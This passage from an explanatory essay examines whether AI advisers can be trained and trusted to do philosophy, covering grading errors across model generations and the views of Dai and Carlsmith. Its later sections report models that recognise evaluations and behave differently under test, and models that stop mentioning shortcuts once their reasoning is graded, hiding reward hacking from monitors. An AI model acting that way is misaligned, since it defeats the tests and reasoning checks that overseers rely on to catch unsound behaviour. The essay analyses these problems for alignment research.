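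Bowkis and colleagues describe a milder version that needs no superhuman system. Training removes the mistakes that graders notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a typical essay contains eight crude mistakes and two subtle ones, and graders catch 90 per cent of the crude ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly what they catch, 2.4 mistakes remain on average, two-thirds of them subtle. The essays are better, but the same graders would now find nothing wrong with them and could no longer take that as evidence that no mistakes remain.

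This example may be too pessimistic, because a system that learns to avoid crude mistakes may become more careful in general. It may also be too optimistic, because AI systems can make mistakes that no person would make and that human graders therefore don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the experiment to the model being tested.

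Small errors in grading could also add up over many generations. Suppose that in each generation there is a fixed chance that the graders reward the wrong thing, for instance elegance instead of soundness, and that no later generation corrects the mistake. Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures below only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Chance of a wrong turn at each rung | Still on course after 5 rungs | After 10 rungs | After 20 rungs |
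|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The odds improve if later generations can correct earlier mistakes. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an error, and a 20 per cent chance of correcting one it inherits, the chance of being free of error is 81 per cent after ten generations and never falls below 80 per cent. So a ladder could work with fairly careless graders if it corrected its mistakes, but without correction it could fail even with careful ones.

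Science has often corrected itself because experiments contradicted scientists' beliefs. Physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Philosophers have objections and counterexamples but no experiments of this kind. Forethought's *Project ideas* warns that people with bad views may lose the judgment they need to replace those views, especially in subjects such as ethics, which have few objective standards of correctness. The same could happen to a line of AI systems in which each generation learns what good philosophy is from the one before.

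Even a ladder that worked perfectly might not settle disputed questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. If graders reward only skill, the farmer could end up with two excellent advisers who disagree about his daughter. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that anyone skilled enough will see that some moral theories are true, as competent biologists see that evolution is true, but biologists also had fossils to study. Developers could build several separate ladders and trust the conclusions they share, though systems trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

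### Wei Dai's other objections

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators were notoriously bad at at the time. He expected the problem with hands to be temporary, because anyone can see a sixth finger, people understand how hands work, and developers can photograph more of them. But in philosophy, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody can state clearly what makes them good, and it is hard to tell whether a system is improving.

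People can easily underestimate how much time feedback takes. If a philosopher needs two hours to grade an essay properly, 10,000 grades take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Developers of coding systems can test 10,000 programs automatically in much less time.

More money could solve that problem, but it wouldn't provide what Dai calls trustworthy grounding. Graders who disagree about mathematics can go back to the proof, while those who disagree about philosophy can only appeal to more graders. Dai fears that if AI systems become better than people at most things while their philosophy stays poor or distorted, it would then be too late to stop. He later thought of one narrow way out, in which the systems realise how bad they are at philosophy and what follows from it, but he expects they would probably lack this kind of insight too.

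Dai also thinks that the published results of scalable oversight have been underwhelming, and that these methods face special difficulties in philosophy. He worries that AI systems may not learn every important part of human philosophy in time, even if they look competent. Partial progress could then make matters worse. Almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy when he wrote, but if they seemed to improve more than they did, many more people might trust them and be hard to dissuade.

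His last objection is that developers seem forced to impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone, reproduce every tradition along with its mistakes, or find some compromise. A reader of his essay on hands illustrated the problem with a model trained to write exquisite philosophy in the style of Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers, who value explicit argument, would call its work bad. A committed phenomenologist might say that analytic work is so bad that it isn't even philosophy. Whichever group grades the first generation on the ladder will pass its taste on to all later generations.

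Dai replied that he would like to work out what people in each tradition are really doing before deciding what to do about their disagreement. If there isn't time for that, he expects developers to choose training texts according to their own taste in philosophy.

### Carlsmith's programme

Carlsmith is more hopeful, although he agrees that philosophy is unusually hard to evaluate. He would start by giving AI systems excellent examples of human philosophy to learn from, especially examples of people applying a principle to a new case in practice, such as a hospital committee deciding whether a rule about "relatives" covers a patient's flatmate of thirty years. The best available human graders would then judge the systems' reasoning, including reasoning they could not have produced themselves. Beyond what those graders can judge, he would rely on scalable oversight, including debate.

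Carlsmith would also study how models generalise to situations unlike those they trained on. For instance, researchers could train a model on worked examples about when doctors may break a confidence, then ask it about lawyers and priests. He suggests letting models reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves in a secure setting, to see what views they end up with. Tools for looking inside models could help researchers check whether the models' reasoning is of a kind they trust.

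This programme answers some of Dai's objections better than others. Carlsmith would deal with the slow feedback by first automating research that experiments can check, then using those AI researchers to improve the methods for judging everything else, which could save a lot of time. But he suspects that scalable oversight has limits. He says a huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if somebody divided up the task and AI systems debated it for them.

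Carlsmith aims only for philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and he doesn't promise a final standard. Readers who believe there are moral truths will therefore find Dai's objection unanswered, and other readers will still have to decide whose reflection counts.

Studying generalisation is the most promising approach because it can expose a bad adviser even when the correct answers are unknown. If a model has learned to protect patients' secrets but its advice allows priests to sell secrets confided to them, the researchers have found a failure. They learn much less from an answer that seems reasonable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that how well a skill has generalised to a task can't be measured directly if nobody can evaluate performance on that task.

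Much of the disagreement is about how many mistakes we can make and still recover. Carlsmith observes that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He thinks we need to get only the next few steps right, and that the worst mistakes are those that put us permanently on the wrong path. He makes an exception for questions about manipulation, because even the AI systems that help with this research will have to judge how far they may influence people. Dai doubts that there will be time to correct mistakes once AI systems are better than people at most things.

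The AI treaty shows why it matters whether a mistake can be undone. If the adviser wrongly recommends joining, the members vote again after two years, though that is too late for patients who died waiting. If it wrongly recommends staying out and the agreement collapses as a result, the government may not get another chance. The minister should therefore probably demand more evidence of the adviser's judgment before following advice to stay out.

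### When the adviser can tell that it is being tested

Both arguments assume that an adviser will behave in use as it did in its tests. Two terms from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) help separate the issues. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested.

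Current models often suspect that they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. It may not have behaved differently as a result, just as a careful employee who suspects that a customer is an inspector may serve everybody equally well.

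Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In Anthropic's audits, an AI judge found that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether newer models behaved better in tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

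A test can lose almost all its value if unsound advisers recognise it. Suppose half of all advisers are sound and always pass, while the unsound ones pass only 20 per cent of the time. An adviser that passes then has an 83 per cent chance of being sound. But if unsound advisers recognise the test 90 per cent of the time, and always behave well when they do, they pass 92 per cent of the time. More advisers pass, but one that does has only a 52 per cent chance of being sound, barely higher than the 50 per cent chance before the test. Apollo Research (2026) expects this kind of concealment to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

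A high rate of suspicion isn't necessarily a problem in itself. If a model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, its suspicion would give it no reason to behave differently there. Trouble arises when it can tell the two apart, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a reason for concern. An earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, and did so most often in the scenarios that mattered most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown. (This came from a different set of tests, so the figure isn't comparable with the 96 per cent.)

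Shulman's proposal is especially vulnerable to this problem because checkable questions tend to look like exam questions. An AI adviser can guess that somebody has the answer to a geometry problem and that nobody has the answer to a question about a farmer's two children. It could treat the two differently without plotting anything. If its developers rewarded correct answers where they could check them and pleasing answers where they couldn't, it may have learned two ways of answering. Its geometry scores would then be no evidence of how it answers the question about the farmer.

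### Written reasoning as evidence

Developers can try to check whether an adviser uses the same method on questions that can be checked and questions that cannot by reading its reasoning. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it can reveal more than the finished advice. For example, if an adviser writes that a farmer seems to prefer his son and then finds reasons to favour the son, a reader can see that the farmer's preference influenced the advice.

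A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence once developers grade it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more figures from the model's safety card. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

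A model can avoid a penalty on its notes either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the second is often easier. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the notes, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. These were small experimental runs, not the training of the model that Google released, but the comparison makes it likely that the grading caused the drop in mentions.

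Telling AI agents that they are being monitored may also affect what they write. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them a monitor was watching.

This is a particular problem for the ladder, because its graders mark how well a system reasons. If they mark the private notes, each generation learns to write notes that graders like, whether or not they reflect how it reached its conclusion. It would be safer to let graders mark only the finished essay and keep the notes for investigators who have no influence on training. Developers who follow Shulman's proposal can do this more easily, since they need to mark only the answers. They could then compare an adviser's notes on checkable questions with its notes on the others. If Adviser A's notes on a forecast start with how often similar events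 have happened, but its notes on the farm start with which child the father seems to like best, its score of 84 per cent gives him no reason to trust its advice about the farm.
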